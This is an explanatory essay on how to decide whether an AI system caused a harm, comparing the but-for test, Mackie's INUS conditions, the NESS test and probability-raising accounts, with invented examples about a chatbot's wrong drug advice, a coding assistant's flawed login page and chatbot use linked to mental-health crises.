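# Choosing a causal standard for attributing harm to AI systems

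## What it means to say that an AI system caused a harm

Attributing a harm to an AI system means concluding that the system caused it. A court does this when it finds a developer liable for an injury, and researchers do it when they conclude that people who use a chatbot fare worse because of it. Any such conclusion depends on the choice of two standards. The *causal standard* is the definition of "cause" that the evidence has to satisfy, and the *standard of proof* sets how sure one must be that the evidence satisfies it. Most of the vocabulary for both comes from epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, and tort law, the law of compensation for injuries.

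An invented case shows how much the word "cause" can cover. Owen, who is 68, takes a blood thinner. His knee hurts, and he asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen as well. The chatbot wrongly replies that the combination is safe, when in fact the two drugs together make bleeding more likely. Owen takes ibuprofen for a week and ends up in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

"Did the AI cause it?" could be asking whether wrong advice about painkillers can lead to bleeding, whether it led to Owen's bleeding, or how many people such advice hurts. Lawyers call the first a question of *general causation* (whether a factor can cause a kind of harm at all) and the second a question of *specific causation* (whether it caused the harm in one particular case). Sanders, Faigman and colleagues explain in *Differential Etiology* that a plaintiff in a toxic-tort case, a suit over a harmful substance,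 has to prove both, and that the evidence on general causation comes from studies of groups.

Inferring the cause of one person's illness from studies of groups is hard. In the 1950s the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. Even an association this strong does not settle on its own why any one smoker died of lung cancer, because some non-smokers die of it too. In *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a guide for American judges, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) place this inference beyond the limits of epidemiology, although courts have developed a large body of precedent for making it about individual plaintiffs.

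A chatbot adds a step to the causal chain, because advice acts only through what a person decides to do with it, whereas ibuprofen acts on the stomach directly. Pharmacologists can show that the tablets cause bleeding, but showing that people take them because a chatbot called them safe requires other evidence.

### Necessary causes, sufficient causes and the but-for test

A *necessary cause* is a factor without which the harm would not have happened. For example, nobody gets the lung disease asbestosis without exposure to asbestos. A *sufficient cause* produces the harm regardless of other factors, as decapitation produces death. Sufficient causes are rare in medicine because people vary. As Green and colleagues point out, a toxic agent generally does not make everyone exposed to it ill. Bad advice is even further from being sufficient, because its recipient can ignore it.

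A factor can be necessary in one case without being necessary for that kind of harm. Smoking is not necessary for lung cancer in general, but a particular smoker might never have had the disease without it. Under the *but-for test*, a factor counts as a cause of a particular harm if that harm would not have happened without it. The chatbot's answer counts as a cause if Owen would otherwise have rung his pharmacist, who would have warned him off, but not if he already had the packet open and meant to take the tablets regardless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law.

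Epidemiologists use a similar definition. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a cause of a specific case of disease as something that was necessary for the disease to occur at the moment it did, given that other conditions are fixed. Because the definition specifies the moment, the advice could still be a cause of the bleed Owen had this week even if he would have had one next year anyway.

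Anyone who applies the but-for test also has to decide what to imagine in place of the event they remove. Without the chatbot's wrong answer, Owen might have received a correct answer, a refusal, or the same wrong answer from someone on a web forum. He escapes harm in only some of these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as vagueness in the meaning of the test, separate from any difficulty in finding out the facts.

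AI researchers face the same choice when they measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. If 30 of 100 beginners complete a laboratory procedure with a chatbot, and 20 of 100 complete it with only a web search, the uplift is ten percentage points. The uplift would probably be larger if the comparison group had no internet access. The measure suits harms that take skill, where the worry is that a system helps someone do what they could not have done alone. Owen's case is different because he was not trying to do anything dangerous.

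### Comparing groups of people

Finding out how many people an AI system hurts requires counting. The counts are usually summarized as a *risk ratio*, the rate of an outcome among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. Suppose 2 in 100 patients on blood thinners who got the chatbot's wrong answer bleed within a year, compared with 1 in 100 patients on blood thinners who didn't get it. The risk ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 would mean no association.

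The ratio alone does not give the number of people hurt, because rates of 2 and 1 in a million have the same ratio as rates of 2 and 1 in 100. If 100,000 patients got the wrong answer, rates of 2 and 1 in 100 would mean about 2,000 bleeds instead of an expected 1,000. The advice would then have caused about 1,000 extra bleeds, provided that it accounts for the difference in rates.

A link between an exposure and an outcome may not be causal. It may be due to *confounding*, which occurs when something else affects both. In an example from Green and colleagues, Florida has a much higher death rate than Alaska, but Floridians are also much older, so the raw comparison is almost no evidence about the dangers of sunshine. In the chatbot example, the most obvious possible confounder is pain. Patients in pain are more likely to ask about painkillers, and also more likely to take them, whatever anyone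 advises. They would bleed more often even if the chatbot had no influence on them.

The best protection is to assign people to the two groups at random, which should make pain, age and everything else roughly even. Researchers cannot ethically do this with something they expect to injure people. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) explains that epidemiologic studies of toxic substances are observational, except for trials of drugs whose likely benefits outweigh their risks. In observational studies, researchers do not control who is exposed to the substance or how much of it they receive. Researchers cannot ethically give people dangerous medical advice at random either, but they can randomise a trial that measures how well volunteers perform a harmless task with AI help.

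Even a fair comparison can show a difference by chance. A fair coin tossed six times will land heads every time in fewer than 2% of attempts. Researchers therefore calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as theirs if there were no real difference. They call a result *statistically significant* when the p-value falls below a level they chose in advance, most often 5%. By that rule, six heads out of six would be significant evidence that the coin is unfair. The 5% level is a convention, and the US Environmental Protection Agency used 10% in its study of second-hand smoke.

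Statistical significance depends on the number of people in a study as well as the size of the effect. A 5% increase in risk can be statistically significant if the study has enough people, and a tenfold increase can fail to be if it has too few.

*Statistical power* is the chance that a study finds a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. A study with 75% power to detect a doubling of risk will miss a real doubling one time in four. Suppose the true rates of bleeding are 2 in 100 among patients who got the wrong answer and 1 in 100 among those who did not. Researchers who followed 100 patients in each group would fail to find a significant difference more than nine times in ten. By the standard approximation, they would need about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of finding one. Green and colleagues distinguish a null result that tends to exonerate the suspected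 agent from one that is merely inconclusive, and the distinction depends largely on the study's power.

### The causal standard and the standard of proof

How we define a cause is a separate question from how certain we must be that something was one, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates. Someone culpably destroys the life preserver on a tugboat, and a crewman later falls overboard and drowns. The but-for test asks a clear question, which is whether he would have lived if the life preserver had been on board. But perhaps nobody would have thought to throw it, or thrown it far enough, and even a thorough inquiry probably couldn't settle that.

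In the other example, two fires, each big enough to burn down a house, join and burn it down. On the but-for test, neither fire caused the damage, because the other would have burned the house down anyway. Most people find this absurd, and courts reject it. More evidence would not help, because the facts are not in doubt and the problem is how the test defines a cause. Owen's case would raise this problem too if he had asked his brother the same question that evening, the brother had also said the tablets were safe, and either answer alone would have persuaded him to take them. On the but-for test, neither the chatbot nor the brother would then have caused him to take them.

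Standards of proof differ with the setting. American civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not, which means a probability above 50%, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A significance threshold similarly sets how much room to leave for chance when reading a study, but it is on a different scale. Researchers calculate a p-value on the assumption that there is no effect, so it cannot be the probability that there is one. Green and colleagues say that lawyers, judges and academics commonly mistake a 5% threshold for a demand for 95% certainty, and so for a far heavier burden than "more likely than not". Raising the threshold to 50% would not turn it into the civil standard. The size of the risk ratio, not the p-value, bears on whether the exposure made one particular person ill. Researchers who use a strict threshold raise fewer false alarms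 but miss more real effects.

(The guide dates from 2011. Kagan, Kaye and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition*, have since extensively revised or replaced all the guides in the series. The points here are elementary statistics and do not turn on the edition.)

Suppose a review panel examines the chatbot's advice and reports that it found no proof of harm. The panel could have reached this finding in several ways.

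The panel may have required the advice to be a sufficient cause, meaning one that injures everyone who receives it. The advice does not meet that standard, because 98 patients in 100 did not bleed. Records on ten million patients would not change this, so anyone who disagrees with the finding can only dispute the definition.

The panel may instead have used the but-for test and required near certainty. Suppose Owen's chat history and his habit of ringing the pharmacist make it 80% likely that he would have stayed well without the chatbot's answer. That probability meets the standard of proof in a civil court but not in a criminal one. The panel has to decide which mistake is worse, wrongly blaming the system or wrongly clearing it, and by how much.

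If it relied instead on the study with 100 patients in each group, it needs more patients or several studies that it can pool, because a looser definition of "cause" would not make up for the small sample.

If confounding by pain explains the whole difference between the groups, the evidence is weak under any definition of cause, and a larger study of the same kind will only give the wrong answer more precisely. The researchers need a better comparison. Kaye and Stern (2025), in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, call the design of a study the most important determinant of its quality.

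### Three accounts of what a cause is

One account defines a cause as a necessary or sufficient condition, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it or that it brings about the harm whatever else is the case. The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed the INUS account, which defines a cause as a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm, even if a different set could also have produced it. The NESS test is a related legal test. The probability-raising account defines a cause as something that makes its effect more likely when other causes are held fixed.

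Courts have drawn on all of these, often treating them as adjustments to a single test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that they are quite different theories of what causation is. That would explain why the same evidence can establish causation on one account but not on another.

If a large, well-designed study found, without dispute, that 2 in 100 blood-thinner patients bleed after the chatbot's wrong answer and 1 in 100 bleed without it, the advice would be a cause of bleeding on the probability-raising account. It would not be a sufficient cause, because most patients who get the wrong answer do not bleed. Nor would it be necessary for bleeding in general, because some patients bleed without it. It could still have been necessary for Owen's bleed. About half of the patients who bled after the wrong answer would be expected to have bled anyway, and the study does not show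 whether Owen is one of them. The excess fraction and the probability of necessity are attempts to put a number on this uncertainty. The advice may well have been an INUS condition, a needed part of a set that also included the blood thinner, the sore knee and perhaps a weak spot in the stomach lining. Showing that would require knowing how the parts work together, and a count of bleeds does not contain that information.

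Conversely, a chat history and a note from the pharmacist that Owen had been about to ring when the chatbot reassured him might satisfy the but-for test in his case, but they would leave the risk ratio unknown. A chatbot that misleads one patient and correctly warns a thousand others could have caused that patient's injury while lowering the overall rate of bleeding.

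## Causes as necessary, sufficient or partial conditions

The strictest account of causation requires a cause to be necessary and sufficient for its effect, so that the effect always follows the cause and never occurs without it. Smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, since some non-smokers get the disease and many smokers never do. The yellow fever virus is necessary for yellow fever but not sufficient, because people who have already had the disease are immune. Rothman and Greenland observe that most of the causes epidemiologists have identified are neither necessary nor sufficient.

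A reviewer who applied this standard would almost never attribute harm to an AI system. People wrote insecure code and gave bad medical advice long before chatbots existed, so AI systems are not necessary for these kinds of harm. They are rarely sufficient either, because harm also depends on the people and safeguards around them. The same standard would rule out smoking as a cause of lung cancer.

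### Mackie's INUS conditions

In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) uses the example of experts who conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. According to Mackie, they mean that the short-circuit, nearby flammable material and the lack of a suitably placed sprinkler were together enough to start the fire, and that the other two would not have been enough without the short-circuit. The experts know that the short-circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire, and that it was not sufficient by itself, since the fire also depended on the other two conditions. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect.

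In his formal definition, A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and some Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. In the fire example, A is the short-circuit, X is the flammable material plus the lack of a sprinkler, and Y covers every other combination that would start a fire, such as an overturned stove beside a curtain. If X could be sufficient alone, any irrelevant detail that accompanied a sufficient set, such as the colour of the front door, could count as an INUS condition.

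The claim that the short-circuit caused a particular fire also requires that the short-circuit occurred, that the other conditions in its set were present, and that no set of conditions sufficient for the fire without the short-circuit was present. Investigators check these points when they trace the course of a fire.

Suppose a company uses an AI coding assistant to build its website, and the assistant writes a login page with a security flaw. The programmer who should review the page skips the review. An attacker probing the site finds the flaw and uses it to copy the customer database. A stolen password would also let an attacker copy the database, but nobody has stolen one, and there is no other way in.

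On the strict account, the flawed code did not cause the breach. It was not sufficient, because a review would have caught the flaw, and it was not necessary, because a stolen password would also have allowed a breach. On the but-for test, the code was a cause, because the database would have been safe that night if the code had been sound. It was also a cause on Mackie's account, because it was an INUS condition, the other conditions in its set were present, and the conditions for a breach by stolen password were not. On the probability-raising account, the answer depends on whether flawed code makes breaches more likely across companies like this one.

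The skipped review and the attacker are causes for the same reason the code is. Mackie considers it arbitrary to call one necessary condition in a set the main cause and another a secondary one. The skipped review and the code can both be causes, so although the assistant's developer might object that the skipped review was the real cause, that is an argument about blame.

A claim of this kind doesn't require a full list of what belongs in X and Y. Suppose two companies are alike in every relevant respect, except that only one has the flawed login page, and only that one suffers a breach. The company without the flaw had no breach, so it had no sufficient set of conditions. The breached company must have had one, and because the companies differ only in the login page, that set must have included the flawed page. Mackie concludes from comparisons like this that the factor is at least an INUS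 condition, where "at least" leaves open that it is necessary, or sufficient by itself.

Controlled experiments approximate this comparison, so a trial can show that AI assistance affects an outcome without identifying the other conditions required for that effect. Causation is harder to establish in a single case such as Owen's, because someone must also show that those other conditions were present and that no different set of conditions sufficient for the outcome was present.

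Later evidence can undermine the conclusion. Suppose the assistant's page also used an outdated software library. If hand-written pages with the same library are breached, and AI-written pages without it are not, the library replaces the AI's code as the suspected cause. Mackie uses this kind of case to answer the objection that such incomplete causal claims cannot be tested, though he grants that no such finding refutes them conclusively.

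### Why a real cause can leave a weak correlation

Rothman (1976), in *Causes*, set out a similar idea to connect philosophers' notions of cause with the quantities that epidemiologists measure. In his model, a sufficient cause is a complete set of *component causes*, each of which the set needs to produce the disease. The disease begins when the last component is in place. A component cause is normally an INUS condition. The components need not act at the same time. Rothman and Greenland describe a head injury that leaves someone with poor balance and, many years later, contributes to a fall on an icy path and a broken hip. VanderWeele (2017), in *The Continuing Need for the Sufficient Cause Model Today*, discusses related models in other fields.

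Under the model, a factor can be a real cause and still barely show up in population data. In our example, the chatbot wrongly told patients on blood thinners that ibuprofen was safe. Suppose this advice causes a bleed in every patient who also has certain partner conditions, such as a weak stomach lining and no pharmacist to ask, and in no one else. The partner conditions hold in 2% of patients. An independent cause makes 1% of all patients bleed regardless of what they are told.

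Among patients who never got the advice, 1% bleed. Among those who got it, 2.98% bleed, which is the 2% with the partner conditions plus the 1% with the separate cause, minus the 0.02% with both. The risk ratio is about 3. In a second population, only 0.2% of patients have the partner conditions, so about 1.2% of those who got the advice bleed and the risk ratio is about 1.2. The mechanism is the same in both populations, since the advice endangers every patient with the partner conditions and nobody else. In general, if x is the share of people with the partner conditions and y the share with the separate cause, the risk ratio is (x + y − xy) / y.

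Weak associations are also much harder to detect. By the standard approximation, researchers would need about 780 patients per group for an 80% chance of a significant result in the first population, and more than 43,000 per group in the second.

The risk ratio also falls when other causes are common. If the partner conditions hold in 2% of patients but the separate cause affects 20%, the ratio is only 1.08, although the advice still adds 1.6 bleeds per 100 patients. A real cause can also produce no correlation. Suppose the chatbot's reassurance prevents a bleed in a different 2% of patients, who would otherwise have taken a more dangerous painkiller. If the separate cause again affects 1%, both groups bleed at the same rate.

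Rothman and Greenland illustrate this dependence on circumstances with yellow shanks, a trait that appears in certain strains of fowl when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one of them and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and concludes that the trait comes from diet. The trait requires both the genes and the corn, but each farmer notices only the one that varies on his farm.

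For a related reason, the shares of harm due to different causes need not add up to 100%. In the same paper's hypothetical figures for head and neck cancer, the yearly rate per 100,000 people is 1 among those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. If the differences are causal, smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases among people who do both, and drinking accounts for 8. These shares, 75% and 67%, add up to more than 100% because some cases needed both causes. Similarly, if an audit attributed 80% of a company's breaches to skipped reviews, AI-written code could also have been a cause of most of the breaches.

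The model also makes it easy to explain away a weak association by suggesting that the partner conditions are rare, but researchers can test that suggestion. In the example, all patients with the partner conditions bleed if they get the advice and 1% bleed if they don't, so a study of those patients alone would find a risk ratio of 100. Until researchers identify the partner conditions and find the harm concentrated among patients who have them, a ratio of 1.2 is weak evidence, because modest confounding could produce it.

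### When either of two causes would have been enough

Suppose someone had also stolen a password. At the same moment that the first attacker gets in through the flawed login page, a second logs in with the password, and each copies the whole database. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. As with the two fires that burn down one house, neither the code nor the password was a cause on the but-for test.

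Mackie's 1965 account does not settle cases in which either of two factors would have been enough to produce the outcome, because it requires that no other sufficient set of conditions was present. He thought that ordinary usage gives no clear answer here and that people are free to adopt a rule. Later he suggested treating the two factors together as one "cluster", which was necessary for the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who act independently, such as two hunters who happen to shoot a third at the same moment, do nothing together.

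A legal test called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set", covers these cases. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed it, and Wright (1985) named it in *Causation in Tort Law*. On this test, a factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that all held and were together sufficient for the harm, but would not have been sufficient without it. The flawed code, the skipped review and the first attacker form one such set, which would not be sufficient without the code. The password and the second attacker form another, so both the code and the password caused the breach. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, called Wright's analysis the most successful and influential recent work in the area.

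Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, contrast the "strong necessity" of the but-for test with the "weak necessity" of NESS. A factor is weakly necessary if one particular set of conditions would not have been sufficient for the harm without it, even if the harm would have happened anyway. The two tests give different results in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls mixed cases. Suppose an attacker breaks into a system with three faults, any two of which would have been enough to let the attacker in. No fault was sufficient alone, and repairing just one would not have prevented the break-in, but each fault is weakly necessary because it was needed to make a pair sufficient.

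In *pre-emption*, one cause produces the harm before another can. Suppose the first attacker breaks in through the flawed code at two in the morning, and the second plans to use the password at three. The security team notices the first intrusion and resets every password, so the second attack never happens. The company would have lost its data that night even without the flawed code, so on a simple but-for test the code was not a cause.

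Specifying the moment of the harm, as Rothman and Greenland do, correctly identifies the code as a cause here, because without it there would have been no breach at two o'clock. This does not help when both candidate causes would produce the harm at the same moment. Mackie discusses a man whose excitement at 4:00 guarantees a stroke at 4:55 and death at 5:00, but who has an unrelated heart attack at 4:50 and dies of it at 5:00. If the heart attack prevented the stroke, the set of conditions that included the excitement was never complete, so the heart attack was the cause and the excitement was not. In the breach, the reset passwords likewise kept a set of conditions from being complete. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, argues that Mackie's theory handles the standard cases of pre-emption.

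A developer might defend a harmful answer by saying that the user would have found the same information elsewhere. If true, this is a complete defence under the but-for test, but not on Mackie's account. He considers two criminals, Smith and Jones, whose boss would have sent others to commit the crime if they had not. In his view, Smith and Jones still caused the crime, because they carried it out and the substitutes never acted. By the same reasoning, the coding assistant's flawed page is a cause of the breach even if a tired programmer would otherwise have made the same mistake.

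The NESS test may count too many things as causes, however. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone sells a gun to a killer who could easily have got one elsewhere. The killer uses that gun, so the sale is a necessary part of a sufficient set of conditions, although the victim would have died without it. Hart and Honoré were reluctant to treat this kind of help as straightforwardly causal. A chatbot that repeats instructions the user already has in a textbook is like the gun seller. A trial among such users would show no uplift, even if all of them had followed the chatbot's version.

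Definitions of harm divide in a similar way. On a counterfactual definition, an action harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. On a causal definition, it harms them if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than some benchmark, such as the normal situation in which strangers do not have their data. When both attackers strike at once, the flawed code leaves the customers no worse off than they would otherwise have been, so it does not harm them on the counterfactual definition. It does harm them on the causal definition, provided that "cause" has something like its NESS sense.

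The counterfactual definition can also cover cases that most people would not consider harm. For example, if a chatbot could have volunteered a winning stock tip but did not, the user is worse off than they would have been with the tip. The causal definition can avoid this result, but only if someone chooses a benchmark.

### Joint effects and background conditions

Mackie's definition can count one effect of a common cause as a cause of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) explains that Mackie himself saw this problem in the example of factory hooters. Hooters in Manchester sound at five o'clock, and a moment later workers in London go home. The Manchester hooters don't cause the Londoners to leave, because London has its own hooters and the time of day sets off both. But they still fit the definition. If the Manchester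 hooters sound, and nothing is present that would make them sound at any other time, it must be five o'clock. Combined with whatever makes Londoners stop work at five, these conditions are sufficient for the Londoners to go home, and the Manchester hooters are a non-redundant part of them.

Confounding can lead investigators into the same mistake about AI. Suppose a company uses its coding assistant only under tight deadlines, which also make it neglect its servers. An attacker gets in through an outdated server unrelated to the assistant's code. Because use of the assistant is a reliable sign of a deadline, investigators can mistake it for a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for a breach.

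Mackie replied that a cause must also be *causally prior* to its effect. As a first approximation, this means someone could in principle have prevented the effect by preventing the cause. Silencing the Manchester hooters would not keep Londoners at work, and banning the assistant would not update the server. This requirement brings back something close to the but-for test. Mackie himself doubted that his fuller analysis of priority succeeded. Wright's version of NESS requires the set to be sufficient under a causal law. This excludes the Manchester hooters as a cause, but investigators can apply it only if they already know which laws are causal.

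Other philosophers have tried to repair the formula. The encyclopedia credits Graßhoff and May with requiring that the list of alternative sufficient sets contain nothing superfluous. Five o'clock and the other alternative causes of Londoners going home already cover every occasion on which they leave, so the set with the Manchester hooters drops off the list. The repair works only for effects that have at least two alternative causes. In *Regularity Theories Reassessed*, Baumgartner argues that most of the objections to theories like Mackie's apply only to very simplified versions of them, though the encyclopedia reports new difficulties for his own version as recently as 2024.

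For the company with the tight deadlines, the repair suggests that investigators need cases where either the assistant or the deadlines were present without the other, such as rushed projects in which nobody used the assistant. If there are no such cases, no analysis of the company's records can show which of the two mattered.

Critics also object that the account counts too many things as causes. A house cannot burn without oxygen, so oxygen seems to belong to the sufficient set as much as the short-circuit does. The breach likewise needed electricity, an internet connection and the people who founded the company.

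Mackie answers that every causal question has a background, which he calls a *causal field*. Someone who asks why a house caught fire on one night and not on others takes for granted whatever was present every night, including oxygen. A cause has to distinguish the occasions when the effect occurs from those when it does not, and a constant feature cannot do that. What counts as a cause therefore depends on the question. If a man develops skin cancer after a dose of radiation, the radiation may explain why he has cancer now and did not before, but it cannot explain why he developed cancer when other men with the same exposure did not.

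The choice of causal field matters more as AI systems become commonplace. Someone who asks why one company suffered a breach when others with the same coding assistant did not is treating the assistant as background, and may well conclude that the cause was a skipped review. If the question is instead why breaches are more common than before such assistants existed, the assistant may turn out to be a cause. Both answers can be correct, so the first does not rule out the assistant as a cause. Mackie concedes that the choice between treating a feature as background and treating it as a possible cause is generally arbitrary. Anyone who publishes a finding about an AI incident should therefore state the comparison they used.

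One can also accept that oxygen is a cause and deny that this is a problem. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, insists on separating the factual question of what contributed to an injury from how far legal responsibility should extend. Hart and Honoré, by contrast, held that the ordinary distinction between causes and "mere conditions" often has a factual basis, according to Lipton in *Causation Outside the Law*. A developer who says that its system was a mere condition of some harm, like the electricity, may be making a factual claim or a claim about responsibility. On Wright's view it is a claim about responsibility, and evidence about what happened cannot establish it alone.

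Mackie's account also assumes that the effect has some necessary and sufficient condition, so that the same conditions always produce the same outcome. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. Investigators can avoid this problem by treating the particular answer as the condition, as the examples here have done. But if chance also affects what people do with the answer, no set of conditions guarantees the harm, and the answer can at most make it more likely.

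## Causes as factors that raise the probability of harm

On the probability-raising account, a cause only has to make its effect more likely, so smoking can count as a cause of lung cancer even though many smokers never develop it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), the account appealed to philosophers partly because the success of quantum mechanics had weakened their belief that every event has a sufficient condition.

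In its simplest form, the account holds that C is a cause of E if

P(E | C) > P(E | not C),

where P(E | C) is the probability of E given that C occurs.

Suppose that 30 in every 100,000 users of a chatbot are hospitalized for a mental-health crisis within a year, compared with 20 in every 100,000 non-users, and that the two groups are alike in everything else that affects the risk. Chatbot use then raises the probability of hospitalization, with a risk ratio of 1.5. The *excess fraction*, the share of cases among exposed people in excess of the number expected without exposure, is (1.5 − 1) / 1.5, or one third, which is 10 of every 30 cases among users.

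The added risk for each user is only 1 in 10,000, but if ten million people use the chatbot, about 3,000 of them will have a crisis instead of 2,000.

A fairly large study could easily miss this effect. If researchers followed 100,000 users and 100,000 non-users and found 30 cases among users and 20 among non-users, the p-value would be about 0.16, well short of significance at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that the data do not rule out at that level, would run from a risk ratio of about 0.85 to about 2.6. The corresponding interval for the difference in risk would run from about 400 fewer crises to 2,400 more per ten million users. By the standard approximation, a study of this size has about a 30% chance of detecting the effect, and researchers would need about 390,000 people in each group to raise that to 80%.

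### Signs, causes and screening off

The simple inequality cannot distinguish a cause from an effect. If users are more likely to have a crisis, then people who have a crisis are also more likely to be users. In the study above, users make up 60% of the cases but only half of the participants. That would also happen if people turned to the chatbot because they were already becoming unwell.

Two effects of the same cause are a problem for this account too, as they were for Mackie's in the factory hooters example. A storm is more likely when a barometer falls, but only because a drop in air pressure causes both.

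Hans Reichenbach (1956) and Patrick Suppes (1970) independently proposed equivalent solutions. Both required a cause to come before its effect and make it more likely, and both required that no earlier or simultaneous event *screen off* the effect from the supposed cause. Air pressure screens off a storm from the barometer reading because, once a forecaster knows the pressure, the reading makes no further difference to the chance of a storm.

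Insomnia could play the same role in the chatbot example as air pressure. Suppose people with insomnia have crises at a rate of 60 per 100,000, and everyone else at a rate of 10 per 100,000, whether or not they use the chatbot. People with insomnia are also more likely to use it, so they make up 40% of users but only 20% of non-users. The crisis rate is then 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30 per 100,000 among users and 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20 per 100,000 among non-users. These rates are the same as before, but now the chatbot harms nobody. Researchers would discover this by comparing users with non-users among people who have insomnia, because the two groups would have the same crisis rate.

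However, the chatbot might cause the insomnia. If late-night conversations keep people awake, and lost sleep leads to crises, then the chatbot causes crises through insomnia. The figures could be exactly the same, and the difference between users and non-users would still disappear among people with the same sleep habits. Researchers who compared only those people would wrongly conclude that the chatbot does not cause crises. Reichenbach and Suppes avoid this mistake by considering only events that come no later than the supposed cause. To apply their rule, researchers have to find out whether the insomnia began before the chatbot use, which a single survey may not reveal.

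### Why other causes must be held fixed

Confounding can also hide a real cause. Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, imagines a population in which smokers exercise much more than non-smokers. If exercise prevents heart disease more effectively than smoking causes it, smokers may have less heart disease overall. Smoking would still raise the risk among both people who exercise and people who don't. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

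A few people are enough to produce one. Suppose a clinic follows 200 high-risk patients, half of whom use the chatbot, and counts how many have a crisis.

| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| No previous crisis | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Previous crisis | 10 of 20 (50%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All patients | 18 of 100 (18%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

Users do worse than non-users in both rows, but better in the total. The total is misleading because most users have never had a crisis before, while most non-users have.

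Cartwright concludes that C causes E if and only if C raises the probability of E in every situation where all other causes of E are held fixed. Anything that C itself brings about should not be held fixed, such as insomnia when C is late-night chatting.

This rule uses the word "causes" on both sides, so it cannot define causation in terms of probability alone. Cartwright accepts this and argues that two worlds could have identical statistics but different causal laws. The two insomnia stories are a small example. An investigator who knows nothing about what else causes crises cannot tell which comparison to make, however many records they have.

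The requirement that a cause raise the probability of its effect in "every situation" is also demanding. John Dupré objected that if we discovered a rare gene that made smoking protect its carriers from lung cancer, hardly anyone would stop saying that smoking causes lung cancer. He proposed that a cause need only raise the probability of its effect on average, in a representative sample of the population. Randomised trials measure this average change in probability.

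Ellery Eells preferred the term *mixed cause* for a factor that raises the risk for some people and lowers it for others. A chatbot could well be one, if it feeds one person's delusions and persuades another to see a doctor. Cartwright's rule would not count it as a cause of crises in the population as a whole, though it might count "using the chatbot while deluded" as one. Dupré's rule would count the chatbot as a cause if it led to more crises than it prevented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a dispute about how best to use the word "cause", since both sides can agree on whom the chatbot helps and whom it hurts. Anyone who reports that a chatbot does or does not cause crises should therefore say whether they mean its average effect.

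### Setting the exposure instead of observing it

Since the 1980s, researchers have largely replaced these definitions with causal models, which represent causes and effects as a network of arrows. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses such models to distinguish two probabilities that the simple inequality conflates. The first, P(E | C), is the probability of a crisis among people who are observed to use the chatbot. The second, P(E | do(C)), is the probability of a crisis if someone intervened to make people use it.

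The probability of harm given an observed exposure can differ from the probability given an imposed one, because an observed exposure is also evidence about whatever led to it. A falling barometer is evidence of low pressure, but if someone forces the mercury down by hand, its level is no longer evidence about the weather. Similarly, heavy use of a chatbot is evidence of insomnia unless someone else decided who would use it.

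In the example where insomnia explains everything, suppose half the population uses the chatbot, so 30% of people have insomnia. If everyone had to use it, the crisis rate would be 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25 per 100,000. The rate would be the same if nobody could use it, so the observed difference between 30 and 20 would disappear.

At the clinic, half of the patients have had a previous crisis. If all patients used the chatbot, the crisis rate would be 30%, the average of 10% and 50%. If none did, it would be 22.5%, the average of 5% and 40%. The chatbot therefore raises the rate, even though users have fewer crises than non-users. These calculations assume that the researchers have measured every factor that affects both chatbot use and crises.

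Researchers who run a randomised trial set the exposure in reality, so they do not need that assumption.

Decisions usually depend on the answer to the interventionist question. Cartwright begins her paper with a letter in which an insurer for college teachers reported that its policyholders live longer than average but admitted that buying a policy would not lengthen anyone's life. Regulators considering limits on a chatbot likewise need to know how many crises the limits would prevent. From here on, 30 per 100,000 is the rate that would result if everyone used the chatbot, and 20 per 100,000 is the rate that would result if no one did.

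### What rates in a group imply about one person

Suppose Ruth uses the chatbot and has a crisis. The rates show that the chatbot causes crises, but Ruth wants to know whether it caused hers. Pearl defined three probabilities that help to state the question:

- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that an exposed person who suffered the harm would have escaped it without the exposure.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that an unexposed person who escaped the harm would have suffered it if exposed.
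- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* is the chance that a person would suffer the harm if exposed and escape it if not.

Ruth's question is about necessity. Someone who has never used the chatbot and is thinking of starting would be more interested in sufficiency.

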